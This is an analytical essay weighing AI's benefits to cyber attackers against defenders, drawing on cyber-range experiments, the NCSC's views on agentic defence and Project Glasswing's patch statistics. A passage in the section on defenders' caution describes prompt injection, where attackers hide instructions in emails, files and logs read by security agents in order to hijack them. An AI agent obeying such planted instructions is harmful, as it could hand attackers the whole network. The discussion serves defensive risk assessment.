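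In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The attacker captured every target on a 6-machine network and a 30-machine network when there were no defenders, but none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. On a simulated military intelligence network, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to zero. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

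A smaller model spotted the attacker ten times sooner but defended that company network much less well. It never replaced the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An assessor who measured only the speed of detection would have ranked the smaller model as the much better defender.

This is the best evidence that active defenders can turn a near-certain attack into a failed one, but the defenders repaired weaknesses as well as catching the intruder, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of interrupting a chain. Several of the researchers work for security companies. The researchers also expect gains in attack to be "matched by equivalent gains on the defense side" as models improve, which is close to the assumption behind symmetric crediting. The experiment can't establish that, because it compares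 one attacker's results with and without defenders.

Responding aggressively to every sign of trouble also has drawbacks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared several automatic responders over 134 trials, and the one that best limited the attacker's damage also placed the greatest burden on the defender.

### Whether anyone responds in time

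The security company CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from a first foothold to another machine or to greater privileges. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In some of the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders took 3 to 15 minutes to finish their first round of strengthening the machines. The figures come from different settings, but they suggest that an automated defender could finish that round before an average intruder breaks out, though not before the fastest one does. It might still be in time for the fastest intruder's later moves.

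The chain formula treats every detection as the end of the attack. Suppose instead that each of five steps takes an hour, defenders detect 40 percent of intruders at the end of each step, and they then need two and a half hours to remove an intruder. Only alarms from the first two steps leave enough time to remove the intruder before the attack is complete, so 36 percent of attacks succeed instead of the 8 percent given by the formula. If AI halves the time each step takes, the whole attack takes two and a half hours, and every attack succeeds because even the first alarm comes too late. If AI also halves the defenders' response time, the success rate returns to 36 percent.

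Equal gains in speed cancel out in this example only because the defenders' gain covers the whole response. Suppose an organisation takes one hour to confirm that an alarm is real and another 23 to decide what to do and do it. An AI model that confirms alarms ten times faster reduces the total from 24 hours to about 23. If the same model makes the attacker only twice as fast, cutting the attack from 30 hours to 15, the organisation can no longer stop an attack that it used to stop in time.

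Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes a similar argument in the September 2026 MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*. Security companies say that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Hutchins rejects both claims. Language models are slow compared with earlier worms. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, and SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable system in less than ten minutes in 2003.

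The part of a ransomware attack that people still do by hand is moving from the first machine to control of the network. Hutchins thinks criminals could have automated much of this years ago with simple scripts, but haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. Breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared, and Hutchins sees little evidence that AI explains the decline since then.

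In the essay, Hutchins mainly objects that defensive AI products speed up the wrong part of the response. In many organisations, the people who watch for alarms have no authority to act on them and must wait for other departments to agree on what to do, which can take days. If removing an intruder takes 30 minutes and intruders take an average of 29 to spread to other machines, even instant detection won't stop the spread. Hutchins would rather have unmistakable alarms disconnect a machine automatically, which existing security software can already do without generative AI. It is better still to remove what the intruder needs, by keeping login secrets out of reach, giving every machine a different administrator password and preventing most computers from connecting to each other.

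These measures make a step in the chain impossible instead of making it visible. An intruder who moves ten times faster still can't exploit a password that doesn't exist. The argument over speed matters much less to an organisation that has done this work, which is presumably why Hutchins has so little patience with it. The argument is also old; Bejtlich (2014) had already observed in *Strategy, Not Speed* that military and national leaders habitually appealed to change and speed when defending their policies.

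Parts of Hutchins's case quickly became outdated. Hutchins estimates that Mythos Preview's attacks on AISI's undefended network cost between $8,000 and $42,000 per success, and infers that criminals would do better to hire people. On the much harder Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, according to Zorz. Hutchins also says that criminals have largely ignored AI agents, but on November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while reducing their costs.

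In the same announcement, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Like Hutchins, it advised organisations to get the basics right. Zero Energy doesn't refute that advice, because AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, the Windows feature that Hutchins recommends for protecting login secrets. The feature worked badly with the range's virtual machines.

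Current AI attackers are also not especially fast. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which is ample time for a team that can remove an intruder within an hour or two of an alarm. An organisation that takes days would lose to Astra, but it would also lose to an ordinary human gang. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless expects attackers to pull ahead, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely.

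### Attacks with only one step

Some attacks have no later steps to interrupt. For example, a company may keep customers' records on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, so that clients can exchange files with it. An attacker who finds a flaw in that server can copy the records at once, so an alarm an hour later comes too late to prevent the theft. A worm that locks files on each computer it reaches leaves defenders just as little time.

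In the table above, doubling both attempts and detection raised the number of successful one-step attacks from 80 to 120. This counts every detected attack as prevented, which is generous to the defender. If detection always came too late to prevent the theft, successes would rise from 100 to 200, and better detection would not reduce them. Only measures that take effect before the theft, such as repairing the flaw or taking the server off the internet, would still work.

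The overall result therefore depends on the mix of attacks. If half of all attempts need one step and half need five, the same two doublings raise total successes from 56 to 68, even though successful five-step attacks fall by half. The total rises whenever one-step attacks make up more than about 30 percent of attempts. This total covers break-ins rather than losses, and a gang that locks an entire network may do far more damage than a thief who empties one server. An assessor would have to weight each kind of attack by the harm it does before judging the benefit of better detection.

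Defenders can make some attacks take more steps, because they decide how their networks are laid out. If a company moves its records from an exposed server to a separate system, stealing them takes several steps instead of one. But attackers choose their goals, and an attacker who expects to be caught before reaching the main database may just take whatever is on the first machine.

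## Why defenders put AI to work more slowly

A criminal gang may get more out of an AI model than a bank that can afford to run the same model for much longer, because the bank has to be far more careful about what it allows the model to do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this argument in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. It starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems."

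Office politics slows defenders down. An attacker wants to know whether an exploit exists for a vulnerability, or how to avoid detection. A defender may know exactly what to do but still has to find a time when a system can go offline, or persuade colleagues to approve a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Heaton (2026) points out in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that buying an AI product doesn't get a change approved. Heaton also quotes Chismon, who describes defense as "a cost of doing business". It competes with a company's other priorities, whereas attacking is the attacker's whole job. A lack of money and staff makes these delays worse, but companies with plenty of both still face them.

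### Clear signals and costly mistakes

An attacker's agent usually finds out quickly whether it has succeeded. In Chismon's examples, which Martin reports, an exploit works or malware "calls home" by contacting the attacker's server. With a signal that clear, an agent can change its approach and try again without supervision. Defensive work often has no such signal. If an agent tightens a company's firewall and no break-in follows for a month, it can't tell whether the change stopped an attack or nobody tried.

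A failed attack often does the attacker little harm, but a defender's agent works on the systems that keep the business running. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN that remote staff use and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defense that does the same, except that they can't berate the attacker. Someone therefore has to weigh each of the agent's actions and answer for it.

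An AI agent that is nearly always right can still cost a company more than it saves. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a year to a company's live systems, the company makes them all, and 99 percent are right. Each right change prevents $500 of losses on average, and each wrong one causes a $100,000 outage. The 990 right changes save $495,000 and the ten wrong ones cost $1 million, so the company would be $505,000 a year better off without the agent.

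Human review can make the arrangement profitable. If a review costs $200 and reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, outages cost only $100,000 a year, and the company gains $195,000 after paying for the reviews. But if it has only enough reviewers for 200 changes, the gain falls to $39,000. Based on a test of the model, this defender would be expected to make 990 good changes, but it makes only 198. That is a discount factor of 0.2, even though the company has bought the model and wants to use it. An attacker whose agent is wrong 99 percent of the time may need no reviewers at all, as long as failures do the attacker little harm.

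The same arithmetic suggests that the defender's disadvantage could shrink suddenly. If the agent's mistakes fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the company gains about $400,000 a year with no reviews, and the reviewers become the main thing holding it back. The company might keep them even once the agent is reliable enough to work without them, because the manager who lets it work alone will have to answer for any outage it causes and will find it hard to claim credit for attacks that never happened.

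### Choosing what to automate

Chismon doesn't advise defenders to avoid AI agents. The NCSC proposes judging the risk of automating an action by five properties: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies one natural interpretation of these properties to two tasks.

| Property | Question to ask | Summarising threat reports for an analyst | Changing firewall rules across a company |
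|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems could the action affect? | None directly | Potentially all of them |
| Impact | What could a mistake do? | Mislead the analyst | Cut off staff or customers |
| Criticality | How much depends on those systems? | Little | Possibly the whole business |
| Predictability | Can anyone foresee the result? | Mostly, and a person reads it | Less so, because rules interact |
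| Reversibility | Can someone undo it? | Yes, by checking the original reports | Yes, if someone saved the old rules, but lost business may not return |

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summaries. But these uses often leave the slowest part of the work to people. An analyst who gets a better summary still has to persuade someone to act on it.

An AI agent that can take actions gives attackers a new target. Guidance from the NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advises organisations to "learn to walk before you can run", Information Security Buzz reports. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Security agents are unusually exposed because they read emails, files and activity logs that attackers may have written. Defenders could use prompt injection against an attacker's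 agent too, but this would probably only foil one attempt, while an attacker who hijacks a defender's agent may gain access to the whole network.

More frequent changes can also cause harm, even when each one is sensible. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned in an August 2026 letter that finding more vulnerabilities and patching them faster could itself disrupt financial firms if they can't safely adapt how they test changes and recover from mistakes (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). An AI model that speeds up patch writing therefore doesn't speed up a bank's installation of those patches by the same amount.

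Electricity companies, hospitals and other critical services need more evidence of reliability before they can use a new tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies missing quality standards as an obstacle to using AI for defense in these sectors. Without a recognised standard, each operator has to decide how much testing is enough, and a cautious one may decide against the tool. Their equipment is another obstacle. In BCS's interview *Securing the age of AI*, the British intelligence agency GCHQ notes that many critical services rely on industrial control systems whose designers did not have security in mind. Attackers can try AI agents on these systems without first showing that the agents are reliable.

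### The attack and defense experiment

The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* show how much a defender's success rate depends on avoiding disruption. They consisted of 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team simultaneously ran one AI agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Defending agents could log in to their own machines as administrators, while attacking agents started with only a network address.

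With two teams in each match, the researchers had 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense:

| What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender patches at least one and keeps services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and no attacker gets in | 15.2% |

On the easiest definition of defense, defenders led by 26 percentage points, a gap that would appear only about 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference. When defenders also had to keep their services running, attackers led by 4 points, and when defenders had to keep every intruder out as well, attackers led by 13. Both attacker leads could be due to chance.

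The differences could also be real and large. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers with services running, and from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers under the strictest definition. The researchers chose a statistical test that they say makes differences harder to find. This makes the defenders' early lead more convincing, but it also made the later finding of no significant difference more likely.

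Of the 25 defending teams that patched something, 11 kept their services fully available, compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing. The agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login, and people had to step in to redirect them. With so few teams, the difference in availability could be chance, and attackers may have caused some of the interruptions. Still, these results make it understandable that organisations hesitate to let agents make changes.

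The matches left out the approval process, so in that respect the defending agents had more freedom than most real ones. The 15-minute limit put attackers who needed several steps at a disadvantage. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders.

Models have improved a great deal since. In December 2025, the same research group reported in a later *Cybersecurity AI* paper that its agents had outperformed thousands of human teams in contests built around fixed puzzles. The group considers that format solved and wants the field to move to contests with live opponents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes such contests, in which models attack and defend against each other across ten machines. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For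 Security Teams*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete alone was doubling about every five months. If that pace held for the 18 months between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the tasks models could complete became about twelve times longer.

The success rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The same progress should also help defending agents make fewer mistakes, though how many fewer is uncertain. One of the AI defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested in 2026 still locked itself out of its own system. An assessor would need to know how often today's best models cause that kind of damage on systems with real users before assuming that defenders can use them as freely as attackers do.

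### Advantages that defenders have

Flake's maxim is too sweeping, because finding a flaw in one's own program before releasing it is a defensive problem that is also technical and has a clear signal of success. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC, Chismon's own agency, notes that defenders can use offensive techniques themselves, by testing applications before they go live and passing the vulnerabilities to developers. An agent that crashes a test copy of a program doesn't cut off any customers, so it can fail as often as an attacker's agent and with as little consequence.

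Software makers such as Mozilla are in this position much more often than the organisations that run their software. Chismon's argument is strongest for an agent that changes live systems and fairly weak for one that looks for bugs in unreleased code, so applying the same discount to all defensive work would be wrong for both. But even when a software maker produces a fix quickly, it doesn't protect users until they install it.

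AI can also help test systems already in use. A commentary from RUSI, a London defense think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of penetration testing on live company networks. Expert Insights quotes the NCSC as saying that, in government, "we're finding vulnerabilities that would have taken weeks or months to find".

Defenders also have information that attackers lack. They have records of normal activity on their networks, and those who write their own software have its source code. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists better threat detection and stronger system protection as two ways defenders can benefit. In the attack and defence matches, inside access probably helps explain why defending agents found a vulnerability 61 percent of the time. But most organisations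 buy their software, so they may have the records but not the code.

A large organisation can run a powerful model on its own computers, which lets it use AI on secret code or patients' records without sending them to an outside company. An intruder who wants to use a model inside someone else's network must run it on the computing power available there or connect to a model elsewhere, which defenders might notice. The defenders' advantage is limited, because an attacker can run a large model on rented machines and send only commands into the victim's network.

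AI companies may give selected defenders a new model before attackers can get it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The value of this head start depends partly on how long defenders take to approve the model for use. A company that gets a model three months before attackers but spends four months deciding how to use it will start using it a month after attackers get access.

Defenders aren't always slower. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports that by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At that point defenders seemed to be putting AI to work first, at least in the part of defense before software reaches its users.

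That lead didn't last long, at least in public reports. In February, the security company NCC Group, commenting on the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), said it had seen little evidence of AI coordinating and carrying out attacks in the many incidents it handled. By mid-November, Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called attacks by AI agents "the new normal" in the internet's background activity. Attackers also took time to adopt the tools, but they seem to have gone from rare to routine use in about nine months.

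### Limits on criminals

Criminals also have problems that a better model doesn't solve. Suppose a gang breaks into ten companies a month but has enough people to negotiate with only four of them. If AI doubles its break-ins to twenty, the gang still collects at most four ransoms a month, although it can now choose the four richest victims. To collect more, it needs more negotiators and more ways to turn the payments into money it can safely spend. Each new accomplice might steal from the gang or report it to the police.

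Access to AI models can also require trust. According to the NCSC post that Whitehouse quoted in late November, attackers ran their agents on cheap, capable open models or on models they bought access to from illegal resellers. A criminal who buys from one of these resellers has little protection if the reseller disappears with the money or records everything the criminal types. Downloading an open model avoids those risks, but the model may be weaker.

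A lack of skill still seems to limit many attackers too, since the attacks in November relied on familiar weaknesses. An agent can supply some of the technical skill, but it's less clear that it can supply the judgment needed to run a profitable criminal business.

These limits reduce what attackers earn more than they reduce the harm attackers do. Some of the November incidents took services offline, which hurts the victim whether or not anyone pays. A spy or saboteur working for a government isn't trying to collect a ransom. So the difficulty of collecting money justifies lowering estimates of how much AI helps attackers when the harm depends on payment, as in much fraud, but by much less when the attack itself does the damage.

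### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC hopes to speed up defense with Cyber Shield, a national program it is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a plan in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would repair them or contain an intruder, possibly without waiting for a person. The NCSC intends to start with government and critical sectors, then move toward systems that can spread commercially. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government allotted £130 million to AI cyber defense in October 2026.

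Under the plan, system owners, government bodies or regulators would set limits in advance, and the agents would act within them without needing approval for each change. In the invented company, this would remove the bottleneck of 200 reviews a year, if the agents made few enough mistakes. The NCSC therefore wants agents that are reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time. But Chismon, at the same agency, acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

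Some parts of Cyber Shield look much easier than others. One planned function is to block known malicious internet domains across the country. Blocking the wrong domain could affect many people, but an operator could quickly unblock it. Automatically changing a power station's controls affects only one site, but a mistake could do permanent damage. The plan also calls for agents to share what they learn across organisations. If that works, one organisation's discovery could protect many others, so a test on a single network would understate the benefit.

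Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, concedes that the program "faces significant delivery challenges" and that the government can't build or run it alone. The outside experts Computer Weekly interviewed welcomed the idea but had doubts, though most work for companies that sell security products. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to keep defense from reaching machine speed in practice. Kevin Marriott of Immersive wants to know whether anyone will act on what the agents find.

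A red agent should be able to find weak passwords and badly configured systems, but someone at the organisation still has to agree to change the passwords. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argues that many organisations fall victim to these weaknesses and that an AI agent wouldn't flag them. That seems doubtful, because when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

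## From a found flaw to an installed fix

When an AI model finds a flaw in a program, nobody is safer yet. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who have to write a patch and release it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. A test of how many flaws a model can find measures only the first of these six steps.

The slowest step in the process limits how many flaws get fixed. Suppose a model raises the number of real flaws found in a program from 100 a month to 1,000, but the maintainers can still fix only 50 a month. The measured uplift is tenfold, but the realised effect is close to zero. The one benefit is that the maintainers can now pick the 50 most dangerous flaws from a longer list, provided that someone can tell which those are.

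### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

The best evidence on the later steps comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview with selected companies and also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious (high or critical severity). Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and agreed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

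The number was low partly because researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that period remained. Anthropic also suspected it was missing some patches that maintainers had released unannounced. But it also acknowledged a real shortage of capacity. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

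By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in the spring. The table compares May and November for flaws of every severity, so its May figures are larger than the 530 and 75. The May counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. The November counts come from a later update of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

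| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about 3. Maintainers probably had more reports to read than this suggests, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

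Most of the 37,966 findings never reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check what its models find, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of those had gone on to maintainers, and Anthropic says a lack of capacity held back many of the others. It sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. This speeds up reporting because the maintainers do the checking themselves.

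### The dispute over 629 and 217

A week after the November update, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published a much harsher assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure".

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two accounts. The figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Of these, 217 are labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The two accounts otherwise agree closely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's analysis lists 4,866 flaws as with maintainers and 217 as fixed. The total of 5,083 reported flaws is four fewer than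 Anthropic's own.

The choice of denominator matters much more than the choice between 217 and 629 as the count of fixes. VulnCheck's 217 out of 37,966 is 0.6 percent, while Anthropic's 629 out of the 5,087 reported flaws is 12 percent, about twenty times as high. The 37,966 include every crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it. It is unfair to judge maintainers against that number, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard of. It is reasonable to use it to judge how much of the model's output has turned into protection, which is 1.7 percent by Anthropic's higher count. An assessor who gave defensive credit for all 37,966 would be counting about sixty times as many flaws as maintainers had patched.

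VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic advertises a 94 percent accuracy rate while marking 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawing 419. The rate covers only the roughly 17 percent of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as correct. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, so VulnCheck seems to be mistaken in taking the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first.

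Still, the objection raises a good question about how many of these flaws would have stayed open without the model. Defensive credit should cover those flaws, but nobody has published a count of them. In June, VulnCheck noticed patches in the ledger that maintainers seemed to have released before Anthropic reported the flaws. Anthropic now counts only patches that came after its report, but a maintainer may have learned of the flaw from someone else in the meantime.

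The strongest part of the criticism concerns the work that reports create for maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 Anthropic reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Exaggerated ratings make it harder to fix the worst flaws first, which is the one advantage of a longer list. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the backlog of reports for the closure of programs that paid for them, including curl's.

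### How many of the flaws attackers used

VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers have exploited two of them, or 0.45 percent. Attackers exploit a similarly small share of all vulnerabilities. According to *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by the security company Qualys, the US government's list of flaws used in real attacks contained 1,517 of the 315,354 vulnerabilities catalogued by February 2026, or 0.48 percent. VulnCheck treats the low rate for Anthropic's flaws as a reason to doubt that they were ever dangerous, but they seem to be about as attractive to attackers as anyone else's. Two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, however, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

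If one flaw in 200 is ever exploited, the 629 patches would stop attackers from using about three flaws. This lowers the value of a discovery to defenders far more than to attackers, who can use the flaw that suits them and ignore the other 199. Defenders rarely know in advance which one that will be. The exploitation rate could rise as AI makes exploits easier to write, which would make each patch worth more.

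### Fixing one's own code

Companies that search their own software don't have to write a report for strangers or wait for a volunteer to read it, and they employ people who know the code. Anthropic says this is the main reason customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, about 100 a day. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 3 a day in open-source software, because Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws those customers found or how serious they were. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox are another example of a company repairing its own software.

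Most of Glasswing's discoveries also come from companies. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source work through October. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large. There is no matching count of patches for the partners' flaws, so the public data on fixes mostly covers open-source projects, where fixing is slowest, rather than companies, where it is probably fastest.

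Careful checking may help as much as ownership does. Cornelißen runs a small project that uses AI to search open-source code and confirms each flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. The figures are his own, and 120 reports spread over 15 projects are much easier to handle than thousands. Still, the result suggests that a fix rate of 12 percent isn't inevitable for volunteers.

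When software makers fix flaws faster, their customers have more patches to install. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News, so customers have some reason to test them first.

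### How long installation takes

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Organisations should fix these flaws first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

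The median of 43 days presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since they fully fixed only a quarter of them. "Fully" seems to mean on every affected machine. If a company patched 990 of its 1,000 computers in the first week and the last ten on day 43, Verizon would record 43 days. If the company never patched those ten, the flaw would count as not fully fixed, even though 99 percent of the computers were patched.

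Qualys, which supplied data for Verizon's report, counts each flaw on each machine separately. By that count, organisations had closed 91 percent of cases by the end of the observation period, and the median time from detection to repair was 9 days among the cases they closed. Verizon's figure of 26 percent is lower because it measures whether whole organisations are protected, not individual machines. An intruder who needs only one way in can use any machine left unrepaired, so Verizon's figure is closer to the risk of a break-in somewhere in the company. Qualys's figure is the better guide for a worm that damages every machine it reaches.

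Organisations don't seem to be fixing flaws more slowly. The median one had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, according to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Multiplying these counts by Verizon's percentages gives about four full fixes in each year. This estimate is rough, but it matches Qualys's data, in which cases grew 78 percent in a year while the median repair time stayed at 9 days. Twenty-eight days after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of affected machines were still vulnerable, up from 27 percent.

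Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that no increase in staff or tools can close such a gap and that organisations must automate their repairs. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells such automation. The claim is also too strong for the data, since a minority of organisations patch likely targets before CISA lists them, and did so 63.7 million times in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024.

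Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these figures mostly describe the period before AI-assisted discovery took off. They therefore show that defenders had no spare capacity when the extra patches began to arrive.

### How soon attackers arrive

Qualys reports that Google's analysts put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at minus seven days in 2025, down from minus one day in 2024. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull the average below zero, so a negative average doesn't mean that attackers usually come first. The average also leaves out the vast majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports a more useful number from Verizon. Attackers used 29 percent of the known exploited flaws of 2025 before the flaws became public, so defenders had at least some warning of the other 71 percent.

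Defenders can have only hours of warning before attacks begin. On November 5, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, fixed a flaw that let outsiders into some systems without a valid password. Markovic's *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (2026) reports that a security company recorded the first attack less than nine hours after the flaw was published. The researcher who discovered the flaw had used swarms of AI agents, so attackers benefited from a defender's use of AI. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit, and the company had seen only eight attempts, all from one address. But Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that another security firm watched an attacker build a working exploit for a critical flaw in nine hours.

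Attackers also lose interest in a flaw over time. According to jcmunera's summary of Verizon's analysis, the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw falls by about half after 30 days, by half again at 90 days and by half once more at around nine months. A machine left unpatched for a year is therefore in less danger at the end of that year than at the start, although a newly built AI agent might make old flaws worth trying again.

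### The patch-delay discount

An assessor can turn these delays into a discount. Suppose organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 43 days. The share still exposed t days after the patch comes out is

2^(−t/43)

On day 4, 94 percent of systems are exposed, and on day 90, 23 percent. If a share u of systems never gets the patch, the formula becomes

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/43)

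With u at 9 percent, the share exposed on day 90 rises to 30 percent, and it never falls below 9 percent.

Verizon's median isn't really a half-life, since it measures when organisations finish rather than when half of their machines are safe. Qualys's data for 2025 provide a check, with time running from the day CISA listed a flaw:

| Days | Half patched every 43 days | Same, with 9% never patched | Qualys's measurements |
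|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 90% | 68% |
| 28 | 64% | 67% | 35% |
| 91 | 23% | 30% | 21% |
| 182 | 5% | 14% | 13% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 9% | 9% |

The simple formula underestimates how many machines defenders patch in the first month and overestimates how many they have patched by the end of the year. No single half-life would fit, because some machines are much easier to patch than others, but dividing the machines into groups gives a better fit. If 71 percent of machines have a half-life of 10 days, 20 percent have one of 80 days and 9 percent never get the patch, the shares still exposed on the five dates are 72, 35, 18, 13 and 10 percent. The first column of the table is still a fair description of a slow organisation, but an assessor should not apply it to every organisation.

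The discount is the share of attacks that the patch arrives in time to stop. In the simple formula, it is 0.06 if every attack comes on day 4 and 0.47 if the attacks are spread evenly over the first 90 days. On Qualys's curve, it is 0.32 for an attack on day 7. A patch installed at the same speed can therefore stop about eight times as large a share of attacks when attackers are slower.

Now suppose that AI makes attackers ten times faster at writing exploits and defenders ten times faster at finding flaws. Attackers then need about 4 days to write an exploit instead of 43, so the share of systems exposed when the exploit is ready rises from 50 percent to 94 percent. Finding flaws faster does not reduce that share, because installation can't start until the patch comes out. An assessor who cancelled the two equal gains would therefore miss the rise in exposure.

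Finding a flaw sooner does move that starting date, but whether this helps depends on what attackers already know. If they have been using the flaw in secret, a patch that comes out 43 days earlier ends the danger 43 days earlier on every machine that installs it. If they learn of the flaw only from the patch, the curve moves to an earlier date without changing shape. With a half-life of 43 days, the average machine still stays vulnerable for 62 days after the release.

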